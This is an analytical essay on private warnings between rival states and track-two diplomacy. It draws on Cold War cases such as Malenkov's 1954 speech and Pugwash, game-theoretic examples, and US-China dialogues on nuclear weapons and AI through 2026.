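Historians and some political scientists doubt that audience costs matter much even in democracies. In "The Cost of Empty Threats: A Penny, Not a Pound" (2011), Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard looked for them in crises since 1945 and found hardly any. Leaders mostly avoided threats that would limit their later choices. Citizens cared more about whether a policy was good than whether it matched the leader's earlier statements, and they cared about national honour whether or not the leader had made a threat. Marc Trachtenberg (2012) examined about a dozen great-power crises and found little evidence that audience costs had decided any of them.

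These critiques are mainly about whether a leader can use his audience to make a threat believable. A leader who receives a warning would be giving up a policy, not a threat, but Snyder and Borghard's findings are still relevant to him. If audiences mostly judge the substance of a decision, Belmar's generals will be angry that the laboratory has closed, however discreetly Arvia asked. Privacy helps a leader avoid appearing to obey a foreigner, but it doesn't help him with colleagues who want the weapon.

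### Why a private request is easier to grant

"Efficient Secrecy" (Shuhei Kurizaki, 2007) explains the advantage of privacy with a model in which one state chooses whether to threaten another publicly or privately. A public threat is more believable because the leader making it would be embarrassed to drop it, but it also embarrasses the other leader if he gives in. A private threat is less believable but easier to give in to. These effects can balance, so that a private threat succeeds as often as a public one, without either side risking an unnecessary war to protect its leader's reputation.

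Suppose Belmar's president gains 4 by changing course but loses 6 if the public sees him yield. If Arvia asks publicly, agreeing would leave him 2 worse off, so he refuses. If Arvia asks privately, he loses the 6 only if the story leaks. If the chance of a leak is *p*, agreeing is worth 4 − 6*p*, which is positive as long as *p* is below two thirds. So he will agree even if a leak is somewhat more likely than not.

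The calculation changes if his colleagues find out anyway. Suppose 3 of the 6 comes from them and the other 3 from the public and foreign governments.

| How Arvia asks | Gain | Expected cost | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|
| In public | 4 | 6 | Refuses |
| In private, with no chance of a leak | 4 | 0 | Agrees |
| In private, with an even chance of a leak | 4 | 3 | Agrees |
| In private, with an even chance of a leak, but his colleagues know anyway | 4 | 4.5 | Refuses |

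In the last row, the leader would agree only if the chance of a leak to everyone else were below one third. If his colleagues alone could inflict a loss of 4 or more, he would refuse even if nobody outside the room ever heard of it.

The risk of a leak rises quickly with the number of people who know. If each person has an independent one-in-ten chance of talking, the chance of a leak is 65 per cent with ten people, and an eleventh raises it above two thirds. With nineteen, the number who joined Johnson and Kosygin for their second lunch at Glassboro, it is 86 per cent. Belmar's president therefore has a reason to keep his scientists out of the conversation, even though they could tell him whether the warning is true.

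Kurizaki's argument should apply more strongly to warnings than to threats. The Arvian virologist makes no demands, so the president has nothing to refuse. He may have to close a building that everyone can see, but people can call this a retreat only if they know that a foreigner wanted it closed. He still faces the other part of the audience cost, the embarrassment of contradicting himself, but he can reduce it by saying that the facts have changed.

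### Malenkov and the end of civilization

The Soviet premier Georgy Malenkov showed in 1954 how much stating a danger in public can hurt a leader in a closed system. No foreigner had asked him to speak. Joseph Stalin had died the year before, and Malenkov was sharing power uneasily with Nikita Khrushchev, the Communist Party's first secretary, and Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister.

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in the Marshall Islands with a yield equal to 15 million tons of TNT, three times what its designers had predicted. Fallout forced the Americans to evacuate nearby atolls and contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, killing one of the crew. On 12 March, a day after the evacuations became news, Malenkov told a meeting of voters that a new world war would mean the end of world civilization. Time's report on the speech, *Facing the Facts*,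 pointed out that Soviet leaders, including Malenkov, had been telling their citizens for years that such a war would destroy only capitalism. In a speech the same day, Anastas Mikoyan, another member of the leadership, kept to the usual line that Soviet nuclear weapons deterred aggressors and protected the peace.

Soviet physicists also warned the leadership that spring, but their written warning came after Malenkov's speech, so he was probably not repeating them. Yuri Smirnov and Vladislav Zubok, writing in the bulletin of the Cold War International History Project (1994), describe a secret draft article by Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet nuclear programme, and three senior colleagues. The minister in charge of the programme, Vyacheslav Malyshev, sent it to Khrushchev on 1 April, with copies to Malenkov and Molotov. Smirnov and Zubok infer that the physicists finished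 it at the very end of March, because they mention that the Americans had already announced two hydrogen explosions. The physicists also mention the *Lucky Dragon*, which returned to port on 14 March, after the speech.

Smirnov and Zubok think Malyshev or Kurchatov probably told Malenkov the substance earlier. This is possible, since Malyshev was one of Malenkov's deputies, but they cite no document showing it. Malenkov could have reached the same conclusion by reading about the American test.

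The physicists went further than Malenkov had. They wrote that defence against hydrogen bombs was practically impossible, that one bomb could flatten buildings within 10 to 15 kilometres, and that about a hundred could make life impossible across the globe. They took some care over how this would look, presenting the article as an attack on President Eisenhower's proposal for sharing nuclear materials for peaceful use. Malyshev, who said he had helped to write it, suggested publishing it under the names of other scientists who were well known abroad and had no connection with the weapons programme. Somebody in the leadership, presumably Khrushchev or Molotov or both, stopped publication anyway.

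Malenkov had to retract his statement within weeks. After Khrushchev and Molotov sharply criticized him at a party Central Committee meeting in April 1954, he declared publicly that the Soviet Union would crush any atomic attack with the same weapons and that capitalism would collapse.

### How much the speech cost him

The Central Committee returned to the speech on 31 January 1955, when it decided to remove Malenkov as premier. According to the excerpts in *Central Committee Plenum of the CPSU Ninth Session, Morning* (1955), Khrushchev complained that newspapers abroad had quoted Malenkov and that foreign communists had taken his words for party policy. Molotov objected that Palmiro Togliatti, the leader of the Italian communists, had repeated the same "gibberish" that month. In another passage, which Smirnov and Zubok quote, Molotov asked why anyone should build socialism if everybody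 was going to die, and said it would be better to hand out coffins.

But the speech was one charge among many, and the remark about civilization takes up two short paragraphs of the committee's decree. Khrushchev read out the decree at a meeting of party members in the Soviet parliament on 8 February, and the *Transcript of a Meeting of the Party group* (1955) contains the full text. The committee accused Malenkov of running the government badly, seeking easy popularity, favouring light industry over heavy industry and neglecting agriculture. It spent much longer on his friendship with Lavrenti Beria, the secret police chief whom the others had arrested in 1953, and on his support for Beria's plan to give up socialism in East Germany.

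Malenkov would almost certainly have lost the premiership even if he had not given the speech. His rivals waited more than ten months after it to remove him, and they had several older grievances. He also seems to have told them that they had looked at the text beforehand, and Khrushchev had no very good answer. Smirnov and Zubok leave open whether Khrushchev believed his own criticism or was only using it. Molotov probably believed his, since he was still defending the orthodox view of war in 1957, when it contributed to the loss of his own position.

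The speech still mattered in a more limited way. It let Malenkov's rivals accuse him of weakness, which fitted the rest of their case, and they made him retract it long before they forced him out. The physicists told the same leaders something more frightening in secret, and Kurchatov ran the scientific side of the nuclear programme until he died in 1960. This was partly because physicists were not competing for the premiership and the leaders needed their bombs. But Khrushchev's complaints were largely about publicity. He told the party members that the phrase about civilization "cannot mobilize but demobilize people" and that enemies abroad had seized on it, complaints that could not have applied to a secret memorandum.

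Khrushchev objected to what Malenkov said as well as to his saying it publicly. He told the party members that a war would end capitalism and extend the communist world. If a Soviet leader had told his colleagues privately what Malenkov told the voters, they would have had less to complain about, but they might still have doubted his commitment to communism.

The leadership did more to save Malenkov's face when it dismissed him. He told the party members that he accepted the whole decree, but that his public statement would leave out some of the reasons because "the international situation has to be considered". In that statement he asked to resign because he lacked experience of local administration, and he took the blame for problems in agriculture. He did not mention Beria, Germany or civilization, so the public and foreign governments did not learn of the political crimes that his senior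 colleagues had heard about. Malenkov stayed in the party's ruling committee and became minister of electric power stations.

### How Khrushchev took over the idea

Within six months of Malenkov's fall, Khrushchev's government was saying much the same thing in private. At the Geneva summit in July 1955, Eisenhower met the Soviet defence minister, Georgy Zhukov, with only a Soviet interpreter present. Eisenhower said that even scientists did not know what would happen if 200 hydrogen bombs exploded within a month. Zhukov replied that if each side dropped 300 or 400 bombs in the first days of a war, one could imagine what would happen to the atmosphere, and that he personally favoured getting rid of such weapons. Smirnov and Zubok assume that Khrushchev had approved Zhukov's remarks.

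The public change came in 1956, when a party congress dropped the doctrine that a new world war was inevitable and endorsed lasting "peaceful coexistence". This was milder than Malenkov's remark, because a communist could want peaceful coexistence without admitting that a war would destroy socialism too. Malenkov had also spoken more or less alone, whereas Khrushchev had the congress adopt the idea, so anyone who attacked it was attacking the party. Khrushchev was also willing to sound dangerous. During the Suez crisis that November, his government reminded Britain and France that Soviet rockets could reach them, which probably made it harder for colleagues to call him timid.

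Smirnov and Zubok believe the physicists' warning influenced this change, and it may have, but so may the American tests and Khrushchev's own experience of responsibility. It is clearer how he avoided losing face. He had condemned the idea in January 1955, but he could still adopt most of it a year later by changing the wording, getting the party's approval first and never mentioning Malenkov.

### Three ways to save face

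Reciprocal steps let each leader say that the other moved. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev agreed to remove Soviet missiles from Cuba, and President Kennedy publicly promised not to invade the island. Kennedy also promised, through his brother Robert, to remove American missiles from Turkey within a few months, on condition that the Soviets kept this secret. Kennedy was plainly worried about losing face, which Americans sometimes describe as an East Asian concern. The arrangement was less useful to Khrushchev, because a secret concession can help a leader only with the few people who know about it. He could not point to the missiles in Turkey when Chinese leaders accused him of surrendering, and his colleagues held Cuba against him when they removed him in 1964.

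Leaders who credit their own experts can change course without appearing to follow foreigners. In 1957 Kurchatov suggested that the physicist Andrei Sakharov study the radiation from nuclear tests. Sakharov estimated that each megaton exploded in the atmosphere might result in about 10,000 victims over thousands of years. He also wrote a version for general readers, and Khrushchev personally approved publication of his articles in June 1958. Khrushchev had already announced a halt to Soviet tests by then, so the articles may have justified the decision more than they caused it. But they let his government present the halt as the conclusion of Soviet science, at a time when many foreign scientists were also calling for an end to testing. If Belmar's president closes his laboratory, the Arvian virologist should likewise let Belmar's academy take public credit for discovering the problem. This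 may be hard for her, particularly if the foundation that paid for her trip wants to know what she achieved.

Ambiguous wording lets each government describe the same agreement in its own terms. The United States and China did this in September 2026, when they agreed to hold regular talks on AI. On 21 September the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the talks would be "called the U.S.-China AI Dialogue", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026). The next day Trump announced that his administration would rename AI "super intelligence", because he thought the word "artificial" made it sound fake. By the end of the week the White House was calling the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" in a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

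*China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, announced a dialogue on artificial intelligence. Apart from the name, the two announcements match closely, and both put the next meeting in the same month.

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House claimed both countries had agreed to use the new term, "super intelligence". Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" it. A Chinese spokesman could have embarrassed Trump by denying the claim, or committed China to Trump's slogan by confirming it. Instead, the foreign ministry said that China attached importance to the American position and respected the American choice of term, according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). The Straits Times notes in *China says it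 ‘respects’ Trump’s ‘super intelligence’ switch from AI* that China neither confirmed nor denied Trump's account. Both governments could then keep using their own terms. Bessent was still saying "SI" in November, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

The disagreement was harmless as long as it was only about a label. But AI researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human, while Trump uses it for AI in general. The two governments also agreed to tell each other about serious incidents, and Berkowitz points out that nobody has said which incidents would count. If a fairly ordinary AI system broke into a power company, a Chinese official could sincerely doubt that this was a "super intelligence" incident, or could claim to doubt it in order to hide what happened.

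The two governments had left more important words unclear in May 2026, when Trump visited Beijing and both sides endorsed "strategic stability". Liu, in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, calls the result "a mutually useful ambiguity", because the White House used it to advertise practical deals and Beijing used it to advertise a doctrine. Such vagueness gets two leaders through a summit, but it would be much less useful in an agreement on virus research if Arvia thought "closed" meant empty and Belmar thought it meant closed to visitors.

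### The case against secrecy

The most practical objection to secrecy is that a private promise is easy to break. Belmar's president agreed to close his laboratory because he was unlikely to suffer the loss of 6 that a public retreat would have brought. A year later, reopening it might be worth 3 to him. If he had publicly promised to keep it closed, and would also lose 6 by breaking his word, he would leave it closed. If he had promised privately and there were only a one-in-four chance of anyone finding out, his expected loss would be 1.5, and he would reopen it. With these figures, he would both make the promise and keep it only if the chance of a leak were between a half and two thirds. That range is narrow, and neither government can measure the chance of a leak.

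Citizens and allies also cannot object to a bargain they have never heard of. Kennedy did not tell the Turkish government about his promise to remove the missiles from its territory, and the following year senior American officials assured Congress there had been no such deal. Robert Kennedy had refused to accept a letter from Khrushchev that put the promise in writing. The United States did remove the missiles in April 1963, but if it had not, Khrushchev would have had very little evidence of the promise to show anyone.

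Secrecy is more worrying still when the subject is a technology that could kill the citizens of both countries. If Arvia's government privately learns that Belmar's virus infects vaccinated people, Arvian doctors need to know too. A government can also use a confidential exchange as an excuse for doing nothing, by hinting to worried scientists that it is already dealing with the problem. And a leader may suffer more if a secret deal is exposed than if he had made it openly. If the president's colleagues would punish him more for a secret bargain than for a public one, so that he would lose 9 instead of 6 if it were discovered, he should agree only if the chance of a leak is below 44 per cent.

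The usual reply is that leaders can explore an idea privately and then commit themselves publicly. President Woodrow Wilson famously called in 1918 for "open covenants of peace, openly arrived at", after the new Soviet government had published the secret wartime treaties of Russia and its allies. He later explained that he had meant to rule out secret agreements, not private discussion of delicate matters. Henry Kissinger's secret flight to Beijing in July 1971 roughly followed this approach. It let Chinese and American leaders find out whether a meeting was possible before either had to defend the idea at home. Within days, President Nixon announced on television that he would visit China, and the two governments published a joint statement at the end of the visit in February 1972. But Japan, one of America's closest allies, learned of the change only shortly before the broadcast and resented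 it for years.

This reply works well when a leader eventually has to sign something. An agreement that each side might gain by breaking needs public commitments and some means of checking them, which a private conversation cannot supply. A warning needs less than that if Belmar's president has learned from it and not merely adapted, because he would then no longer value reopening the laboratory at 3.

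## How unofficial talks reach government decisions

The experts from Arvia and Belmar left their meeting with a list of ways to report laboratory accidents, but they had no authority to adopt any of them. Transfer is the movement of ideas like these from unofficial talks into a government's thinking or policy, and the fifth premise of the case for private warnings depends on it. *Track 2 Dialogues* (Fisher, Tadevosyan and Çuhadar, 2023), a review for the United States Institute of Peace, defines transfer more widely to include effects on other groups and on society. Inclusive Peace's *Transfer from Track Two Peacebuilding to Track One Peacemaking* (2022), a study of the wars in Yemen and Syria, describes how ideas can move up to official negotiators, down to the public or sideways to other unofficial groups. A private warning mainly needs to move up, but sideways movement can also help. If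 ten other virologists in Belmar have heard about the infected technicians, the health minister will find it harder to suppress the report.

### Four routes into government

The simplest route is a briefing: the Arvian chairwoman telephones an official she knows and describes the list. Many officials don't want to be briefed. Peter Jones, who has organised many unofficial dialogues, explains in Global Brief's *The Future of Track Two Diplomacy* (2015) that outside ideas can complicate officials' lives and make them fear losing control of a subject. He quotes George Shultz, Ronald Reagan's secretary of state, who more than once had his diplomats tell a foreign government that the United States had nothing to do with an unofficial initiative. Organisers therefore like to invite retired senior officials, whose former colleagues still take their calls.

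Participants can also carry ideas into government by taking office themselves. Jerome Wiesner, an American engineer, attended the Pugwash conference in Moscow in late 1960 and became President Kennedy's science adviser a few weeks later. *Talking to the Enemy* (2007), Dalia Dassa Kaye's RAND study of unofficial talks in the Middle East and South Asia, mentions a Pakistani general who took part in several dialogues, wrote a book in favour of cooperation and became ambassador to Washington. The general, Mahmud Ali Durrani, later became Pakistan's national security adviser. The prime minister dismissed him in January 2009 after he publicly confirmed that the surviving gunman from the Mumbai attacks was Pakistani. Nobody can predict which participants will rise this far, so Kaye advises organisers to consider inviting some people who are initially hostile to the talks.

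Officials sometimes take up proposals from unofficial talks. Kaye lists several measures that Indians and Pakistanis discussed unofficially before their governments adopted them, including advance notice of ballistic missile tests. Indian policymakers who had attended workshops also took foreigners' proposals for an organisation to monitor such measures and presented them as their own. This saves face but removes evidence of where the idea came from.

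In the remaining route, the idea starts inside a government, as the accident telephone did when Arvia's foreign ministry asked the chairwoman to sound out the Belmarians. Diplomats can take the idea up formally if the Belmarians are interested, and Arvia has made no official proposal if they dislike it. The experts' work is useful, but they have tested a policy that officials were already considering and would be wrong to claim the idea as theirs.

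### Why success is hard to prove

A match between a proposal from unofficial talks and a later policy is weak evidence that the talks influenced the policy. Organisers will usually have a match to report, even if nobody in government read their papers. Suppose the virologists' list contains twenty ideas, and each had an independent one-in-ten chance that officials would think of it themselves and include it in an agreement. The chance that at least one would appear in an agreement is 88 per cent.

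An internal memorandum that cited the talks would be much better evidence, but governments often keep such papers secret, and informal talks produce few of them. Participants' memories are a poor substitute, because participants know much less about what a minister did afterwards than about the talks themselves. Inclusive Peace drew on 24 interviews and three workshops with people involved in peace efforts in Yemen and Syria, who offered some examples of effective transfer but gave little detail and were often cynical about what the efforts had achieved. Çuhadar and Dayton, in *Oslo and Its Aftermath*, also relied on participants, gathering lessons from Israeli and Palestinian practitioners who reflected on their own work.

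Most of the evidence on transfer from problem-solving talks comes from single case studies, according to Fisher and colleagues. It is hard to generalise from these studies, since researchers have an obvious reason to study talks that led somewhere. Çuhadar (2009), in *Assessing transfer from track two diplomacy*, compared four Israeli and Palestinian initiatives on water and Jerusalem and found that they influenced the process of the official negotiations more than the outcome. She observed successful transfer to the outcome only once, when the organisers worked effectively to pass the idea on, the negotiators were open to outside information and there was political will. One success is too few to show which of these conditions mattered most.

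Çuhadar also found that transfer often had problems when ideas or people from the talks reached only one side's negotiators. Such one-sided transfer is probably common. If each government has an independent 30 per cent chance of taking up an idea, both will do so 9 per cent of the time and exactly one will 42 per cent of the time. When only one does, its delegation arrives at the negotiation with proposals that the other has never considered. One-sided transfer can matter less for a warning. If only Belmar takes up the news about the vaccinated technicians, its laboratory still becomes safer, unless its president will act only when Arvia does too.

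Kaye divides the process into three stages, which need not happen in order. In "socialization", a small group of influential people learns new ways of thinking about security. In "filtering", the ideas spread to legislators, journalists, universities and citizens' groups. In the last stage, governments change their policies. About 750 people, including some 200 from armed forces, took part in Middle Eastern dialogues during the 1990s, and senior Iranian advisers later gave talks that echoed the dialogues' vocabulary. But the ideas mostly failed to spread beyond the participants, some of whom left with a worse opinion of their adversary. Filtering probably matters less in a closed political system, where the public has little say.

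Iranians and Westerners discussed Iran's nuclear programme unofficially for years before the 2015 nuclear agreement, and some of them later worked on the official negotiations. Jones thinks the unofficial talks probably did not cause the agreement, but he is certain that they helped the two sides become familiar with each other's concerns. People are easier to trace than ideas, because the same name can appear on lists of participants and negotiators, but this overlap does not show that the talks changed what the person thought.

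### Pugwash and the 1963 test ban

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain from testing nuclear weapons anywhere except underground. At a Pugwash meeting in 1962, American and Soviet scientists developed the idea of "black boxes", sealed instruments that would monitor seismic activity remotely. British Pugwash (2025) holds that this meeting and later discussions influenced the treaty. Rethinking Security's *Pugwash dialogue across divides* (2025) makes the same claim in almost the same words, so the two sources are hardly independent. Both also date the signing to October 1963, but the governments signed the treaty in August and it came into force in October.

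The black boxes addressed an obstacle, the dispute over inspections inside the Soviet Union. If instruments on Soviet soil could identify more tremors as earthquakes, the Americans could manage with fewer inspections. The main steps that followed are well documented.

1. In August 1962 the United States and Britain formally proposed a partial ban that left out underground tests, as an alternative to a complete ban. The Soviet Union rejected it.
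2. Late that summer, the Pugwash scientists put forward their black boxes.
3. In December Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy offering three automatic stations on Soviet territory and two or three inspections a year.
4. Early in 1963 the Americans lowered their demand to seven inspections. The Soviets would not go above three.
5. In August 1963 the three governments signed a partial ban, which required neither black boxes nor inspections.

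The Soviet government adopted the black boxes as policy within about four months, which is quick for any government. The Soviet scientists at the meeting probably contributed to this. They may also have had permission in advance, in which case Moscow was using them to test reactions to the idea. Either way, the treaty did not use the black boxes. Its basic design had already been proposed by about the time the scientists met, and Khrushchev accepted that design only after the attempt at a complete ban had failed.

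Better instruments might not have satisfied some Americans. According to von Hippel and colleagues, opponents of a ban exaggerated how well the Soviet Union could hide an explosion, claiming that testing in a huge, deep cavern could reduce the seismic signal by a factor of 300. A senator who believed this would have wanted more inspections no matter how many black boxes the Soviets accepted.

In a draft memorandum of September 1972, Mikhail Millionshchikov, who led the Soviet Pugwash group, listed the test ban among several agreements that he thought had resulted from Pugwash proposals. Slides on the website of ICTP, a physics centre in Trieste, quote the memorandum from his papers. It is more interesting than an anniversary booklet because he was writing for the leadership of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, not the public. But the Academy supervised his group, so he had good reason to show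 it results.

Other influences on the treaty were at least as strong. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both leaders, and people in many countries were afraid of fallout. In *The Role of Scientists in Reducing Nuclear Threats*, von Hippel (2025) argues that politicians are more likely to listen to scientists if the public is engaged, and gives the 1963 treaty as one example. Scientists helped create the public concern, but they did much of this by publishing at home, without Soviet colleagues. The magazine editor Norman Cousins, also a private citizen, has a claim to some credit. The historian Allen Pietrobon (2016) describes how Cousins served twice as Kennedy's emissary to Khrushchev, in 1962 and 1963, to get the stalled talks moving. As an emissary, he could convey what Kennedy wanted with an authority that no Pugwash committee had.

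Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, distinguish between direct influence on policy and influence on the climate of opinion in which governments make policy. They think Pugwash arguably influenced the climate of opinion and may have influenced policy directly, but note that many relevant records are still classified. The scientists seem to have contributed directly to a Soviet offer that failed, and may have contributed indirectly to the 1963 treaty by giving people like Wiesner a better understanding of the Soviet position. The case for Pugwash's influence on the 1972 treaty on missile defence is stronger. Evangelista's research, which Kraft and colleagues regard as the seminal work on Pugwash, emphasises the conferences' role in preparing that treaty.

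### American and Chinese weapons scientists

The US National Academy of Sciences set up its Committee on International Security and Arms Control in 1980 and began regular meetings with Chinese scientists in 1988. The Chinese group included people who had worked on their country's nuclear weapons and could judge a technical argument and repeat it inside laboratories closed to Americans. The meetings continued for decades, through several changes of leadership in both countries. John Holdren, who chaired the American committee for about ten years, became President Obama's science adviser in 2009.

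In 2008 the two groups published their most visible product, a bilingual glossary of about a thousand nuclear security terms. The Chinese word usually used for "deterrence", *weishe*, can also mean using threats to make a rival do something. An American who said his country's missiles were only for deterrence could therefore have sounded as if he were admitting to coercion. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites research suggesting that a shared glossary helped the two countries cooperate on nuclear security.

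In 2015, the five recognised nuclear powers published an official glossary of nuclear terms, and China led the work. The governments may have borrowed from scientists, since the Chinese already had experience with the 2008 glossary. It could also be a coincidence, because definitions are one of the few things that rival nuclear powers can work on without giving anything up. Minutes in which Chinese officials discussed the earlier glossary would help settle the question.

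The effect of the Academy's dialogue on China's weapons policy is harder to judge, because American pressure and China's concern for its image were changing that policy during the same years. The scientists very likely helped China's community of arms control specialists grow.

### Brookings and Tsinghua on AI

The Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and John Allen, a retired American general who was then president of Brookings, led the two sides in its early years. Two of the American participants, Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman, discuss it in the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026), which they recorded at a UN conference. Both had worked in Obama's White House, Hass on China and Edelman on technology. Edelman had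 just appeared on stage with Xiao Qian, his counterpart from Tsinghua.

The members look for areas where the two countries' policies could overlap, and leave their governments free to ignore or disown whatever they find. Edelman argues mainly that people outside government have time for this work. They can spend a hundred hours on one dialogue or write a fifty-page study of every detail, which officials cannot do. He does not claim that they have better access than diplomats. The members are most concerned that AI could draw the two countries into a conflict neither wants. Edelman also mentions that terrorists or criminals could use AI for hacking or to make biological weapons.

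The main setbacks have come from outside the dialogue. Edelman says that the two governments do not trust each other, and that the state of relations affects every conversation between their citizens. Hass describes progress as "very jagged", because some meetings seem to achieve nothing and others achieve a lot. Edelman found it significant that people in Beijing were saying the technology was moving too fast for their own government to keep up. This admission has some credibility, because a Chinese speaker gains little by making it to Americans.

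Neither man names a government decision that came from the dialogue. That makes them more credible as witnesses, but after seven years of meetings Brookings has no public example of the talks influencing a government. The dialogue may have had effects that its members cannot discuss, or it may mainly have improved their own understanding, which would be useful only if they brief someone or take office.

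### The 2024 statement and the return of military talks

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, meeting in Lima, agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who had taken part in unofficial talks on military AI, told NPR in *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) that the agreement was "only possible by years of quiet dialogue" on the subject in track-two talks.

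Shanahan's claim seems too strong if it is read literally, to mean that the two leaders would not have made the statement without the unofficial talks. The United States had already committed to human control in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, and in May 2024 a State Department official publicly urged China and Russia to do the same. American diplomats therefore already had the idea, and could raise it themselves at the two governments' first official AI talks, held in Geneva that month. The promise was also easy to make, because few leaders would want a machine to start a nuclear war without their approval, least of all a leader who has gathered as much power as Xi.

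A weaker version of the claim is plausible. Chinese officials have long been reluctant to discuss nuclear weapons with Americans, and in July 2024 China suspended official arms control talks to protest American arms sales to Taiwan. Four months later, Xi agreed to a sentence about nuclear weapons. By then, Chinese generals and scholars had discussed the subject with Americans for several years, which may have made the sentence easier for his officials to approve. Shanahan was well placed to know what people said in the talks, but less so to know what persuaded Xi's staff. A Chinese official's account would be much better evidence of that.

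China cut off several military channels with the United States after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022. Sarah Beran, who was the senior official for China on Biden's National Security Council, told NPR that the Americans floated ideas in track-two dialogues about how senior the participants in renewed talks should be and what they should discuss. The administration then negotiated over these ideas through formal channels. In November 2023, Biden and Xi agreed to resume military talks.

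Beran is a better witness than Shanahan because she was working on China policy inside the government that used the talks. She also gives a sequence of steps that historians could one day check against the archives. But her claim is narrower, because both governments had held military talks before 2022 and didn't have to learn anything new about their purpose. They might have resumed them without the unofficial discussions. China had refused to let its defence minister, Li Shangfu, meet his American counterpart while he was under US sanctions, but it dismissed him in October 2023, a few weeks before Biden and Xi met.

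If true, Shanahan's claim would matter more for private warnings than Beran's. Beran describes officials using experts to test a proposal, which works only if officials already want something. But a warning often starts with scientists who are worried before their governments are. Scott Kennedy, who takes part in an economic dialogue that also covers AI, told NPR that such talks can gain time and lay groundwork but need some support from both governments to work.

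### What makes talks effective

Guest and colleagues wrote their 2023 report for people who organise dialogues on AI safety, particularly between Americans and Chinese. They took their advice from three kinds of source:

- Three earlier cases: the Pugwash conferences, a series of AI workshops between East and West that began in 2019, and the 1975 Asilomar conference in California, where biologists discussed the dangers of recombining DNA.
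- Writing on track two, mostly two handbooks by experienced practitioners. These handbooks are mainly about violent conflicts, often between groups inside one country.
- The authors' own reasoning. They acknowledge that they had limited experience of AI safety dialogues.

None of these sources compares similar dialogues with and without a given practice, so even the advice based on cases is tentative.

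The evidence is strongest for access to decision-makers, because researchers have compared several dialogues. Fisher and colleagues report that participants close to power have better information and more influence but are often less willing to think critically. Practitioners call this the autonomy dilemma. Belmar's former health minister can telephone the president, but he may have approved the laboratory himself. In the Israeli and Palestinian case, official mediators, particularly the Americans, carried some of the ideas from the unofficial talks into the negotiations. Two great powers rarely have a mediator, so the participants have to pass on the ideas themselves.

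Part of the argument for putting technical experts beside diplomats rests on past cases. Paul Berg, the main organiser at Asilomar, thought that technical discussions, such as how to create organisms that could not survive outside a laboratory, had kept the scientists interested. Dobrynin complained after Glassboro that a diplomat could not answer technical objections, which suggests that the Soviet side also needed technical experts. Xu and Sun (2024), in *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue*, write that most people in track-two talks on AI have come from foreign policy or the military. This is their impression, but Sun works at the Tsinghua centre that hosts the Chinese side of the dialogue with Brookings and has little reason to exaggerate the problem.

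The Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA is a very good example of planned follow-up. The US National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, had set up an advisory committee on the subject before the conference, and the committee first met the day after it ended. The agency then based its safety rules on the scientists' recommendations, and similar bodies abroad did the same. In South Asia, by contrast, Kaye found no established way of passing ideas to officials beyond informal contacts. The comparison is not quite fair, since the biologists at Asilomar were not enemies, but organisers can at least arrange for a named official in each capital to expect a report.

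The evidence on interpretation is mixed. The nuclear glossary is a real case, and Guest and colleagues cite research that links subtly wrong translations of Chinese documents to American misunderstandings of Chinese AI policy. Their advice to hire interpreters who know machine learning is a judgement, but a sensible one, because an interpreter who didn't know the field could easily translate "loss of control" as a phrase that suggests political unrest.

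The case for confidentiality rests mostly on what participants say they prefer. The organisers of Pugwash considered it essential, and Samm Sacks, an American expert on Chinese technology, told NPR that people in unofficial AI talks speak more candidly when they don't have to reach a public consensus. But Berg thought that inviting journalists to Asilomar had made its recommendations more legitimate. As a compromise, Guest and colleagues suggest that participants publish a joint statement but that nobody reveals who said what. Confidentiality protects a Belmarian participant from newspapers and from colleagues abroad, but usually not from his own ministry.

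Practitioners strongly recommend keeping a dialogue going, and Kaye expects any notable influence on policy to take a long time. The best argument for continuing is that nobody knows when officials will be receptive. Research reviewed by Fisher and colleagues suggests that officials are most likely to take up an outside idea when circumstances are changing and they are looking for new approaches. A group that has met through several useless years may then be the only one with a proposal ready. However, foundations tend to stop paying for talks that seem to be failing, so long-running dialogues will look more productive than dialogues in general. Nobody knows how many participants should change from one meeting to the next, either. Guest and colleagues think that keeping the same people strengthens relationships, while bringing in new ones adds to their number, and they leave the balance to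 the organisers.

The advice to agree on an agenda beforehand rests almost entirely on judgement. Hass says on the Brookings podcast that the Biden administration's only official AI meeting with China was "shambolic", because the two sides arrived with different ideas of what they would discuss and achieve. That is only one example, and the talks were official rather than private. The advice is easy to follow, but an agenda that both governments accept may leave out the danger that one of them least wants to discuss. A sensible organiser would therefore leave some time unscheduled, since the Arvian virologist first described her infected technicians over dinner.

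### Signs of success short of a treaty

A warning can succeed without any agreement between governments, so the absence of a treaty does not show that it failed. *Best Practices in the Measurement and Evaluation of Track Two Dialogues* explains that a standard test is hard to design because dialogues differ and people want to measure different things. It proposes taking repeated snapshots of a dialogue to see what changes. A similar method should work for governments if the observer looks for changes that would be unlikely without the talks.

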